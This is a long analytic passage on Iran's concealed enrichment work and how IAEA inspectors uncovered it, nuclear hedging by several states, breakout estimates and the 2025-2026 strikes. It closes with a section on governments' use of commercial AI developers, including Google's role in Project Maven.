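American intelligence almost certainly knew about Natanz before the press conference. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis collected the evidence in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). In December 2002 the trade journalist Mark Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. About six months before his report, and so before Jafarzadeh spoke, they had given the IAEA the coordinates of both sites. The agency had assigned a few people to study commercial satellite pictures of them.

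George Tenet, the CIA director, said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to think Iran had surprised his agencies. He had a strong motive to say so after their failure in Iraq. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, is a better witness because he confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press even though it meant admitting that his agency had known about the sites before the public did.

The Americans may also have had an informant. The journalist Ron Suskind wrote that they had recruited Urs Tinner, who worked for the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Khan ran a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology, and Tinner could help identify its customers.

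How the opposition group got its information is less clear. Lewis thinks someone leaked American intelligence to the group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the evidence came from Israeli intelligence. Neither offers proof. The group credited its own network inside Iran, and the quarrel with the governor's office sounds like something a local source would know. The group may have combined a leak with its own reporting.

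Whoever found the site first, the publicity put Iran under pressure to respond. A month after the press conference, ElBaradei asked the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, to confirm the press reports, and Aghazadeh agreed to a visit. Iran postponed the visit from October and canceled it again in December. That month CNN broadcast satellite pictures of Natanz, and the State Department's spokesman said that Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility", according to the Acronym Institute. The burial was suspicious but not conclusive, since a government that feared air strikes might bury a civilian plant too.

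ElBaradei finally saw Natanz in late February 2003. Iran had nearly finished a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings already in place. Next to it, workers were building a plant for over 50,000.

Iran could argue that it had not yet been required to declare Natanz, because it still followed the old 180-day rule on plant designs and accepted the IAEA's newer rule only during ElBaradei's visit. The IAEA left Natanz off the list of reporting failures it published that June. However, the 180-day rule would not have excused Iran if it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye.

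### How Iran's account changed

The IAEA reported on the investigation three times in 2003. The first report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), came out in June. It describes how inspectors first asked in February to visit the Kalaye workshop and take environmental samples. Iran refused, saying that it would have to allow this only if it had an Additional Protocol in force, which it had not signed.

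Iran then gave way a little at a time:

- **March.** Iran let the inspectors into part of the workshop. It kept them out of one building, which it said was for storage and for which no keys were available.
- **May.** They saw the whole workshop but could not take samples.
- **June.** Iran said it would consider allowing samples during a visit by the agency's centrifuge experts. The visit took place, but the inspectors got no samples from Kalaye.
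- **July.** Iran refused again, saying it wanted to propose a "comprehensive solution" to all the questions about enrichment.
- **August.** The inspectors took their samples between the 9th and the 12th.

By August Iran had considerably altered the building. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, it had removed equipment and moved internal walls. Iran's official explanation, according to the IAEA's second report, was that it was turning a storage site into a laboratory for testing materials. The inspectors warned that the changes might make their sampling less accurate.

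Meanwhile the IAEA had two other reasons to suspect that Iran had tested a centrifuge with uranium. One was that 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas was missing. In 1991 Iran had secretly imported about 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which the institute says came from China. Iran admitted this only in February 2003, after the supplier had confirmed the sale in response to the agency's repeated questions. When inspectors examined the containers in March, they noticed that one of the small cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared.

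Iranian officials blamed leaking valves. In April they said they had noticed the leaks only a year before, and by August they had added that the storeroom reached 55 degrees Celsius in summer. The agency's specialists did not accept this explanation.

The other reason was the quality of the machines at Natanz. Iran said it had started its program in 1997 and worked from published papers and computer models. The agency's centrifuge experts recognized an early European design. They also judged that nobody could have reached that level without testing the machines with uranium gas, because no other country had. This judgment from experience could not by itself show where or when the tests had taken place, but it gave the inspectors reason to pursue the missing gas.

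On 16 September the agency gave Iran the results from Kalaye. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. The IAEA's board had already given Iran until the end of October to answer all the agency's questions. On 21 October Aghazadeh signed a letter admitting that Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye. The third report, by the IAEA in November, sets out Iran's new account, which differed from the earlier ones on nearly every important point.

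| Subject | What Iran said at first | What it had said by November 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the centrifuge program | 1997 | 1985 |
| Source of the design | Published papers and computer models | Drawings from a foreign middleman around 1987, plus some 2,000 imported parts |
| Tests with uranium at Kalaye | None | Several between 1999 and 2002, reaching 1.2 percent uranium-235 |
| The missing 1.9 kilograms of gas | Leaked from faulty valves | Used in the tests at Kalaye |
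| Kalaye's old centrifuges | Scrapped | In storage elsewhere in Tehran |

Iran was still giving inspectors false answers that October. Early in the month, Iranian officials said they had scrapped the centrifuges from Kalaye, but at the end of the month they showed the inspectors the machines. The officials had no detailed technical reports on the centrifuge tests. The man who had run the research from 1992 to 2001 supported the new account with his personal notebooks.

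An enrichment level of 1.2 percent is useless for a weapon and too low even for most reactor fuel. But the IAEA concluded that the equipment had been capable of separating uranium on a pilot scale, so Iran should have declared Kalaye.

### What else the inspectors found

The inspectors found that Iran had also used accounting losses to hide material. Any laboratory that processes uranium loses some as waste and residue, so a modest reported loss looks normal. In 1998 Iran had reported losing 13.1 kilograms of depleted uranium dioxide while making experimental fuel. In fact, its scientists had put about 7 kilograms of this into targets for the research reactor in Tehran and had separated a small amount of plutonium from some of the targets.

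Iran had used more of the material it claimed was lost to make uranium tetrafluoride, which can be converted into the gas fed into centrifuges. It denied this until August 2003, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had found traces of the compound in waste from another experiment.

The plans for Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak also did not fit its stated purpose. Iran said the reactor would make medical and industrial isotopes, which requires hot cells, the shielded rooms in which technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. The drawings Iran provided in July showed no hot cells, but according to press reports it had been trying to buy manipulators and leaded windows for them abroad. In October Iran said that it did plan two hot cells, but could not design them until it knew what equipment it could get. This explanation is reasonable, though a country would also use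 hot cells to separate plutonium.

The second oddity was uranium metal. Iran had made it in 113 experiments and was planning a production line, but none of its existing or planned reactors used metal fuel. Officials first said the metal could serve as radiation shielding. They later admitted they had also wanted it for a secret program to enrich uranium with lasers.

Iran also gave inspectors a false description of its laser program. In May 2003 the opposition group named two more enrichment sites, at Lashkar Ab'ad and Ramandeh, west of Tehran. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons programs, listed both as unconfirmed centrifuge plants. When inspectors reached Lashkar Ab'ad in August, Iranian officials told them it had been a laboratory for laser fusion and spectroscopy. In October Iran admitted that it had set up a pilot plant for laser enrichment there in 2000, run experiments on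 uranium metal in late 2002 and early 2003, and dismantled the equipment in May.

Ramandeh turned out to be mainly an agricultural research center. The inspectors also followed up press reports of enrichment at an industrial complex in Kolahdouz, in western Tehran. They saw no sign of enrichment there and took samples. Tips from outside Iran therefore helped the inspectors decide where to go, but the inspectors could not assume the tips were right.

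### What the particles could show

Inspectors collected the samples from Kalaye by wiping up dust. Inspectors had devised the technique in the 1990s to examine a bombed nuclear site in Iraq, where they could not collect ordinary samples. According to the IAEA, they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels and found uranium at every level from depleted to highly enriched. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* explains that environmental sampling works because every process releases a little material, however well sealed it is. Cleaning never removes all of it, so the building work at Kalaye failed to hide the tests.

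Inspectors now use cotton squares ten centimeters across. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* describes how a laboratory in Austria screens each cloth and gives it a code, so that partner laboratories elsewhere do not know which country it came from. Bulk analysis measures the average composition of everything on the cloth. Particle analysis examines single grains and can show how enriched the uranium is, how old it is and whether it has been in a reactor. Together the methods can detect less than a trillionth of a gram.

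Particle analysis is the more useful method for detecting a hidden program. If a cloth holds a million grains of natural uranium and three of highly enriched uranium, the average enrichment will look natural, but the three grains will reveal that enriched material was there.

The samples from Kalaye and Natanz contained both low enriched uranium (below 20 percent uranium-235) and highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more). This was alarming because Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent. Iran attributed the particles to centrifuge parts it had bought, which it said in a March 2004 statement "had been previously used" (Iran 2004).

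There were good reasons to take this seriously. Inspectors had found some of the particles at the Natanz pilot plant before Iran introduced any uranium there, so they could not have come from running the plant. The samples also contained more than one type of highly enriched uranium and varied from one centrifuge casing to another, as might happen if the parts had different histories. In his testimony *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Albright (2007) credited the Khan network with giving Iran the ability to build centrifuges. Pakistan, Khan's country, had used centrifuges to make bomb material.

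Blaming the particles on contaminated foreign parts also embarrassed Iran, because it contradicted the country's claim that it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help. Iran dropped that claim in August 2003, at the same meetings where it brought up the imported parts.

The IAEA found particles enriched to 36 percent in one room at Kalaye, and the contamination suggested "more than just trace quantities", according to a February 2004 agency report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*. This was harder to explain, because it seemed a lot to have rubbed off a few used parts. But Iran had moved contaminated equipment, which can spread particles to rooms where nobody enriched uranium. An official quoted in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* said of such traces, "Unfortunately we don't learn much about it".

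To test Iran's explanation, the agency compared the particles with samples from centrifuge parts that Pakistan provided in 2005. The results on balance supported Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium had come from, but in early 2006 the IAEA (2006) was still looking for the source of the low enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones.

The most alarming particles did a great deal to expose the program, because Iran had to explain them and could not do so without admitting that it had foreign suppliers. But they were mostly not evidence that Iran had made bomb material. The tests Iran did carry out at Kalaye involved much less enrichment than the particles first suggested.

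Swipe samples could not show what the program was for, because uranium enriched for a power station looks the same as uranium enriched on the way to a bomb. In November 2003 the IAEA said it had "no evidence" that the undeclared work was related to a weapons program, but that after so much concealment it would need time to conclude that the program was peaceful. In a report four years later, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency still could not draw conclusions about the "original underlying nature" of parts of the program.

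### Iran's reason for the secrecy

Iran said it had hidden the work because of sanctions. In his October 2003 letter, Aghazadeh asked the IAEA to consider his government's fear of an "expansion of illegal sanctions" that would deny Iran its right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV of the NPT. Iranian officials have also claimed American pressure on suppliers drove them to the black market.

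Iran did face pressure over its nuclear purchases. Albright's testimony mentions several failed attempts to buy research reactors and a 1995 attempt to buy a complete centrifuge plant from Russia. In 1997, China promised the United States that it would cancel a planned uranium hexafluoride plant. If Iran had told the IAEA about every purchase, Washington would probably have heard and tried to stop the next one. Ben-Gurion had defended the secrecy at Dimona similarly, by pointing to the Arab boycott.

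Sanctions are a good explanation for why Iran hid its suppliers, but not for all of its conduct. Iran decided in 1985 to build centrifuges, long before the cancellations of the 1990s. It also kept lying after Natanz was public and Kalaye's imported parts were already in the country. By the summer of 2003, its false statements were making sanctions more likely. Officials may have been protecting the Khan network, hiding a military purpose or avoiding admitting to earlier lies, and the 2003 inspections could not show which.

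### Fordow, Turquzabad and later claims

Iran accepted an Additional Protocol in November 2003 and suspended enrichment, but it later abandoned both commitments. In 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old 180-day rule for declaring new plants. That March, Albright warned that Iran could build a secret centrifuge plant without the IAEA noticing, and that intelligence agencies had only a remote chance of finding one without luck or an excellent human source.

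By then Iran was already working on such a site, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, French and British leaders announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching it. A senior American official told reporters that Iran had disclosed the plant only because it knew the site had been discovered. Common Dreams (2009) disputes this, arguing that American intelligence did not know why Iran had come forward. It suggests that Iran may have felt less need for a secret reserve plant because it was less afraid of an attack than in 2007.

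The size of the Fordow plant alone was suspicious. Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges there, compared with more than 50,000 at Natanz. A plant that small would take many years to fuel a single power reactor, but Albright estimated that it could make enough material for one or two bombs a year. Iran said it wanted a protected plant in case someone bombed Natanz, which could also explain why Fordow was small and underground.

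The next disputed site was a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly in September 2018 that Iran was storing nuclear equipment there. Iran said the place was for cleaning carpets. The containers that had stood in the yard were gone by the time IAEA inspectors took swipe samples in early 2019, but the inspectors found particles of processed natural uranium, which carpet cleaning would not explain.

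In a report on 31 May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Turquzabad and two older sites, Lavisan-Shian and Varamin, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept leftover nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and the agency did not know where the material or equipment had gone. It also said it had no credible indications that such a program was still running. The agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June, the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites.

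The National Council of Resistance of Iran has continued to name suspected nuclear sites. In May 2025 it alleged that a supposed chemical company near Ivanaki, in Semnan province, was a cover for extracting tritium, a form of hydrogen that can make nuclear weapons more powerful. Iran denied it. The group offered satellite pictures and unnamed sources, but no measurements. Its earlier tips about Natanz, Kalaye and Lashkar Ab'ad give inspectors good reason to check the sites it names, but it has been much less reliable about what happens inside them.

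## Civilian nuclear programs kept as weapons options

By June 2025 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs, if it enriched the uranium a little further. It had made this uranium at declared plants that IAEA inspectors visited, so it no longer depended on a secret workshop like Kalaye Electric. Even so, nobody outside the leadership could be sure what Iran meant to do with the plants.

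Under the NPT, a government can complete the slowest part of a bomb program lawfully, with inspectors watching, and put off deciding whether it wants a bomb.

### Capability, hedging and the decision to build

In *Influence without Arms* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts a country as having latent capability once it has the equipment to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, regardless of its leaders' intentions.

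Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), described nuclear hedging as a policy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, the means to build a bomb within a few weeks to a few years. A government may get some of the benefit by letting others believe that it has the option.

Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) divides hedgers by how far they have gone toward a bomb. Technical hedgers have the technology but no particular plan for it. Insurance hedgers would build a bomb if a threat grew or an ally abandoned them. Hard hedgers have done much of the weapons work and are waiting for a political decision. Narang puts Japan among the insurance hedgers and Sweden among the hard hedgers.

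A state that decides to build a weapon begins work with few civilian uses, such as machining uranium metal into bomb cores or testing explosives that compress a sphere evenly.

### Sweden

Sweden's supreme commander publicly asked for nuclear weapons in 1954. The country was already planning reactors that would use natural uranium and heavy water, as Dimona did. Sweden had uranium ore but could not enrich it, so these reactors would have let it generate power without foreign fuel. They would also have produced plutonium suitable for bombs if the operators removed the fuel early.

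AB Atomenergi, the civilian company developing the reactors, cooperated with the defense research institute. In 1958 the government refused to let the institute design a bomb but allowed it to study protection against nuclear attack. This permission was broad, because studying what a bomb would do to Sweden requires learning how bombs work.

The Swedish government called its policy "freedom of action", and Swedes debated the bomb in parliament and the press. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, and in 1970 it abandoned its large heavy-water reactor at Marviken before loading any fuel. In 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that weapons research had continued until 1972. The reactors had never been secret, and the dispute was about where research on protection against nuclear weapons ended and bomb design began.

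### India

India's CIRUS reactor near Bombay came from Canada and started up in 1960 with American heavy water. India had promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement provided for regular inspections. By the mid-1960s India had a plant that could separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. Indian scientists justified the plant by pointing to future reactors that would burn plutonium, much as Israel had done at Dimona.

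On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase sounded more plausible then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and the NPT has an article about sharing the benefits of such explosions. India had not joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it. Canada considered the test a breach of its reactor agreement with India and ended its nuclear cooperation. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, acknowledged in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

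India did not immediately build an arsenal after its 1974 test. The test proved that India could make a nuclear explosion, but its leaders left open whether they would arm themselves. Supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export rules. India did not test again until 1998, when it declared itself a nuclear-weapon state.

### Taiwan's research institute and Chang Hsien-yi

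Canada also sold Taiwan a heavy-water reactor of the same general type as India's. It went to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which formally belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Council but worked closely with the military's weapons institute. Taiwan had wanted a bomb since China tested one in 1964. It had also signed the NPT, and the IAEA inspected the reactor. In the 1970s American pressure forced Taiwan to give up a laboratory for separating plutonium.

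Taiwan's nuclear institute kept working toward the ability to build a bomb within months of an order. That goal resembles hedging, but Narang classes Taiwan with the states that tried to build a bomb in secret, and Taiwan was also hiding weapons research from its main ally. Either label is of limited use when the same institute does both civilian and weapons work.

Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, was passing information to the CIA, which brought him and his family to the United States in January 1988. Washington then pressed Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, to end the program, and Taiwan shut the reactor down. Chang could explain what his colleagues intended to do with the fuel rods and how far they had got, which inspectors could not learn from counting the rods. His information also reached Washington before Taiwan had a bomb, whereas Vanunu's photographs of Dimona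 appeared about two decades after Israel built its first bombs.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan has far more separated plutonium than any other country without nuclear weapons. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tons, with 8 to 9 tons in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms are enough for a first bomb, so the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs.

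A civilian plan that went wrong can explain most of Japan's plutonium surplus. Japan has little fuel of its own, so from the 1950s it planned to run reactors on recycled plutonium. The reactors meant to use it came late or failed, but Japan kept having plutonium separated from its used fuel, partly under contracts with British and French plants.

But some officials also saw the military value. A 1969 Foreign Ministry policy paper recommended that Japan forgo nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. It is direct evidence that officials considered hedging, but one ministry's paper is not enough to explain fifty years of energy policy.

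Japan's inspection record is good, but the plutonium in a large plant is hard to measure exactly. In 2003 Japan disclosed that 206 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than 25 bombs, was unaccounted for after 25 years of operation at its Tokai reprocessing plant. Officials attributed most of the gap to plutonium left in waste and to overestimates of how much the used fuel had contained. Nothing suggests that anyone stole or diverted it.

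### How much of the work comes first

Enrichment gives an advantage to a state that wants to keep a weapons option, because most of the work goes into reaching the low levels that civilian reactors need. Natural uranium contains about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000. To reach 3.67 percent, a plant has to remove about 809 of the other 993 atoms. Going from there to 20 percent requires removing about 156 more, from 20 to 60 percent about 23, and from 60 to 90 percent only about 4.

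Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). For a given amount of feed, product and waste, the formula is:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V(x) stands for (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]. If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 SWU. The formula then gives these shares:

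| Enrichment | Use | Uranium needed to make 1 kg at 90 percent | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | 218 kg | None |
| 3.67 percent | Power reactor fuel | 27 kg | 64 percent |
| 20 percent | Research reactor fuel | 4.6 kg | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | The highest level Iran stockpiled | 1.5 kg | 98 percent |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation did a similar calculation for Iran's actual stock. Producing its 60 percent uranium had taken about 55,330 SWU, and enriching all of it to 90 percent would take only 564 more, about 1 percent of that amount. This last step is even smaller than in the table because the figure matches a calculation that leaves about 20 percent uranium-235 in the waste. A government in a hurry might well accept this, since it saves centrifuge time but wastes some uranium.

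A small plant with 1,000 centrifuges, each able to do 5 SWU a year, could finish the 564 SWU in about six weeks and have enough uranium for a first bomb in under five days. Natanz was built for more than fifty times as many centrifuges. A country with a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent could therefore finish enriching it in a plant much harder to find than Natanz.

### What breakout time measures

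"Breakout" usually means producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and breakout time is an estimate of how long that would take. That time depends on how many centrifuges a country has, how good they are, how much uranium it can feed into them, and how enriched that uranium already is.

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers was meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. It limited Iran's centrifuges and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), capped its stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

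In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the breakout time at "probably less than one week". But that is not how long Iran would have needed to build a bomb. It would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape the metal and fit it into a working device. American estimates for those steps ranged from several months to a year. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, gives estimates for the whole job:

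| Estimate | What it includes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Under the 2015 agreement | Bomb-grade uranium only | At least a year |
| May 2025 | Bomb-grade uranium only | Probably less than a week |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | Uranium and a bomb | About three to six months |
| After the June 2025 strikes | Uranium and a bomb | About nine months to a year |

Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* points out that specialists could make a bomb's other components in a laboratory while centrifuges enriched the uranium, and that outsiders would struggle to detect this work. Adding the two times together may therefore overstate how long a bomb would take, though it would still take much longer than the breakout time alone.

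The estimate also assumes that a government would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, although neither they nor the IAEA have publicly described evidence that it was making bomb material in secret. A State Department official called breakout a "useful metric" for setting negotiating goals. It served that purpose well because negotiators could trade centrifuges against kilograms of material, but it does not account for a country's intentions, which were not open to the same kind of bargaining.

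### Iran's option before the strikes

American intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped an organized weapons program in late 2003. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* argues that Iran shrank and better concealed its weapons work while building up enrichment. Iran's main obstacle at the time was producing bomb material. If the report is right, Iran chose to do the hardest part, enrichment, in public, where it could cite a treaty right, and hid the smaller, more incriminating weapons work.

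Albright had described the possibility in 2007, when Iran was installing its first 3,000 centrifuges underground at Natanz. He thought Iran would probably make low-enriched uranium, which it could later use to build a bomb quickly.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 184.1 kilograms enriched to up to 20 percent and 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. The 60 percent uranium made up less than 5 percent of the total weight but accounted for about half of the separative work. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT had ever enriched uranium to that level.

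Power reactors have no use for uranium enriched to 60 percent, so Iran's stock did not fit the rest of its declared program. The stock might still have been a bargaining chip. When the IAEA's board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of this uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. A government that wanted only a bomb would have had less reason to announce the increase.

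Israeli and American intelligence agencies agreed about Iran's capability but disagreed about its intentions. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that Israel bombed a building at Parchin in October 2024 after Iran allegedly resumed research on high explosives. By February 2025, both countries' agencies had apparently detected a team of Iranian scientists looking for a faster, cruder way to build a bomb, but American agencies still judged that Iran was not actively building one. Such a team may be carrying out an order to build a bomb, or reducing the time needed to build one if the order comes.

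### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. When the fighting ended on 24 June, the attacks had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the attacks knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges.

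The IAEA believed that about half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was in tunnels at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* suggests that American missiles may have been meant to collapse the tunnel entrances. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the uranium's location hardly mattered, because Iran could not make a weapon without the uranium metal plant that the strikes had destroyed. This was true only as long as Iran lacked a replacement, and a workshop that made enough metal for a few bombs could be much smaller than an enrichment plant.

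Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September but canceled the agreement in November, after the agency's board passed another resolution. In February 2026 the agency saw from commercial satellite pictures that vehicles were regularly moving around the tunnel entrances. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. American forces mostly hit conventional military targets. The IAEA's satellite pictures showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water production plant at Khondab, near Arak. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) reports that attackers also hit a uranium-processing plant at Ardakan and a site at Karaj. In May, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb, the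 same estimate as after the first round of strikes.

A truce began in April. In June the two governments reached a memorandum that would have required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium in return for sanctions waivers, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July. In November President Trump acknowledged that the war was not over but said "We don't need a deal with Iran", according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*.

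The IAEA still cannot say where the uranium is or how much remains. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant. The agency assesses that the stock is still in Iran. Iran's foreign minister said in March that it was under rubble and his government had no plan to recover it. Inspectors have not checked either statement on site.

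Iran has also declared an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

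### Whether an option protects a country

Fuhrmann argues that a latent capability can deter an attack, because an attacker has to consider that the victim may respond by building a bomb and might eventually use it. Tristan Volpe, who developed the distinguishability theory with Vaynman, argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a government can also use a latent capability to bargain, by offering to stop short of a bomb in exchange for something it wants. Volpe thinks this works best at a middle level of capability, because nobody takes the threat seriously if the capability is too low or trusts the promise to stop if it is too high.

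The 2015 agreement is the best evidence that the program gave Iran leverage, since Iran obtained sanctions relief by accepting limits on it. In June 2026, after two rounds of bombing, the United States was still willing to offer sanctions waivers in return for diluting the uranium. But many of those sanctions were punishment for the nuclear program, so Iran was partly recovering what it had lost because of the program.

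There is also some evidence of deterrence. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that Iran's ability to advance its program, or build a weapon, appears to have initially helped restrain the American response to attacks by Iran's proxies. This is hard to confirm because the United States had other reasons to avoid a wider war.

The counterargument is that a nearly finished bomb frightens an enemy before it can protect its owner. Unlike a country that can threaten to use a weapon immediately, a hedger can only threaten to build one, which gives the enemy both a reason to strike and time to do it. Albright warned in 2007 that an attack might become more likely as Iran's enrichment advanced. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and it bombed one in Syria later in 2007.

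According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, Iran's leaders probably saw the bomb option as more valuable and more dangerous as the country's other defenses weakened during 2024. They probably chose to advance weapons work quietly while trying to lower tensions. If so, they picked the course most likely to alarm Israel if its spies discovered the work.

The attacks on Iran are strong evidence that a latent capability does not reliably deter a determined enemy with better forces. They are weaker evidence that the capability caused the attacks, because Israel and Iran had been striking each other since 2024 over other matters. Japan has had a much larger weapons option for decades, and no one has threatened to bomb it. It has an alliance with the United States, regular inspections and no enemy that expects it to build a weapon soon. Those differences probably matter more than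 the number of bombs each country could make.

### Signs that a government is using its option

Inspectors can lose access years before a confrontation. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, more than four years before the 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites. But Iran was also using inspections as a bargaining tool, so the change was weak evidence of whether it had decided to build a bomb. Rising enrichment is also weak evidence of such a decision, though it is a good reason to worry because it shortens the time to a weapon whatever the government intends.

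Moving uranium out of declared storage, or enriching it to 90 percent, would be much stronger evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, inspectors would have detected either step while they had regular access. But a careful government would leave these steps until last. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Going for the Bomb* describes how Iran could finish most of its weapons work first and divert the uranium only in the final two months. Iran might gain a few more weeks by keeping inspectors out of a plant such as Fordow and blaming a fire or an accident.

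Work on the bomb itself could give an earlier warning, perhaps by several months to a year. Signs of this work include explosives tests, uranium metal casting and the reassignment of weapons specialists. None of these needs a large building, so a satellite is unlikely to detect them, and ordinary safeguards inspectors may have no reason to visit the laboratory. In Taiwan, detection depended on a deputy director who was willing to talk.

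By American estimates, the strikes on Iran roughly doubled the time it would need to build a bomb, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown when the uranium was moved. The United States has since offered up to $20 million for information on the program. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran complained about the reward in a letter to the IAEA and asked the agency to keep what it knows confidential.

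## State work inside commercial AI developers since 2017

Armed forces and intelligence agencies in the United States and China buy AI from companies whose main business is civilian, and they keep some of the work secret. But nobody has publicly documented either government hiding a program inside a commercial AI developer behind a cover story, the way the Soviet Union hid biological weapons work inside Biopreparat. The known cases are contracts, some of them classified, and a few government orders.

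### A scale of four steps

| Step | What outsiders know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public contract | The customer, the supplier and roughly what the work is | The Chinese army's published purchase notices |
| Classified contract known to exist | That a company works for an agency, but little about the work | OpenAI's 2026 contract for the Pentagon's classified systems |
| Compelled cooperation | Often only what the company is free to disclose | The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models |
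| Concealed program | Nothing, or a false account | None documented |

The empty last row is only mildly reassuring, because Biopreparat ran for more than fifteen years before a senior insider defected, and OpenAI has existed only since 2015.

The scale also leaves out who decides what the company builds. A state capability program is AI development directed by a government for its own military, intelligence or strategic use. The government chooses which abilities the company trains into a model, and pays or orders the company to do so. A government that only uses a company's model is an ordinary customer, even if the user is its army. Most of the cases below involve this kind of use.

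### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. The Pentagon announced the project. Google joined that September as a subcontractor to the lesser-known ECS Federal and did not announce its part. Google's engineers adapted image-recognition software to identify objects such as vehicles in the footage.

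Google's managers discussed what to tell the public about the deal, but the company ultimately said nothing. In emails that the *New York Times* published in 2018, Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, suggested promoting the deal as ordinary cloud computing and avoiding "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". That would have been a partial cover story, since Google did sell the Pentagon cloud services.

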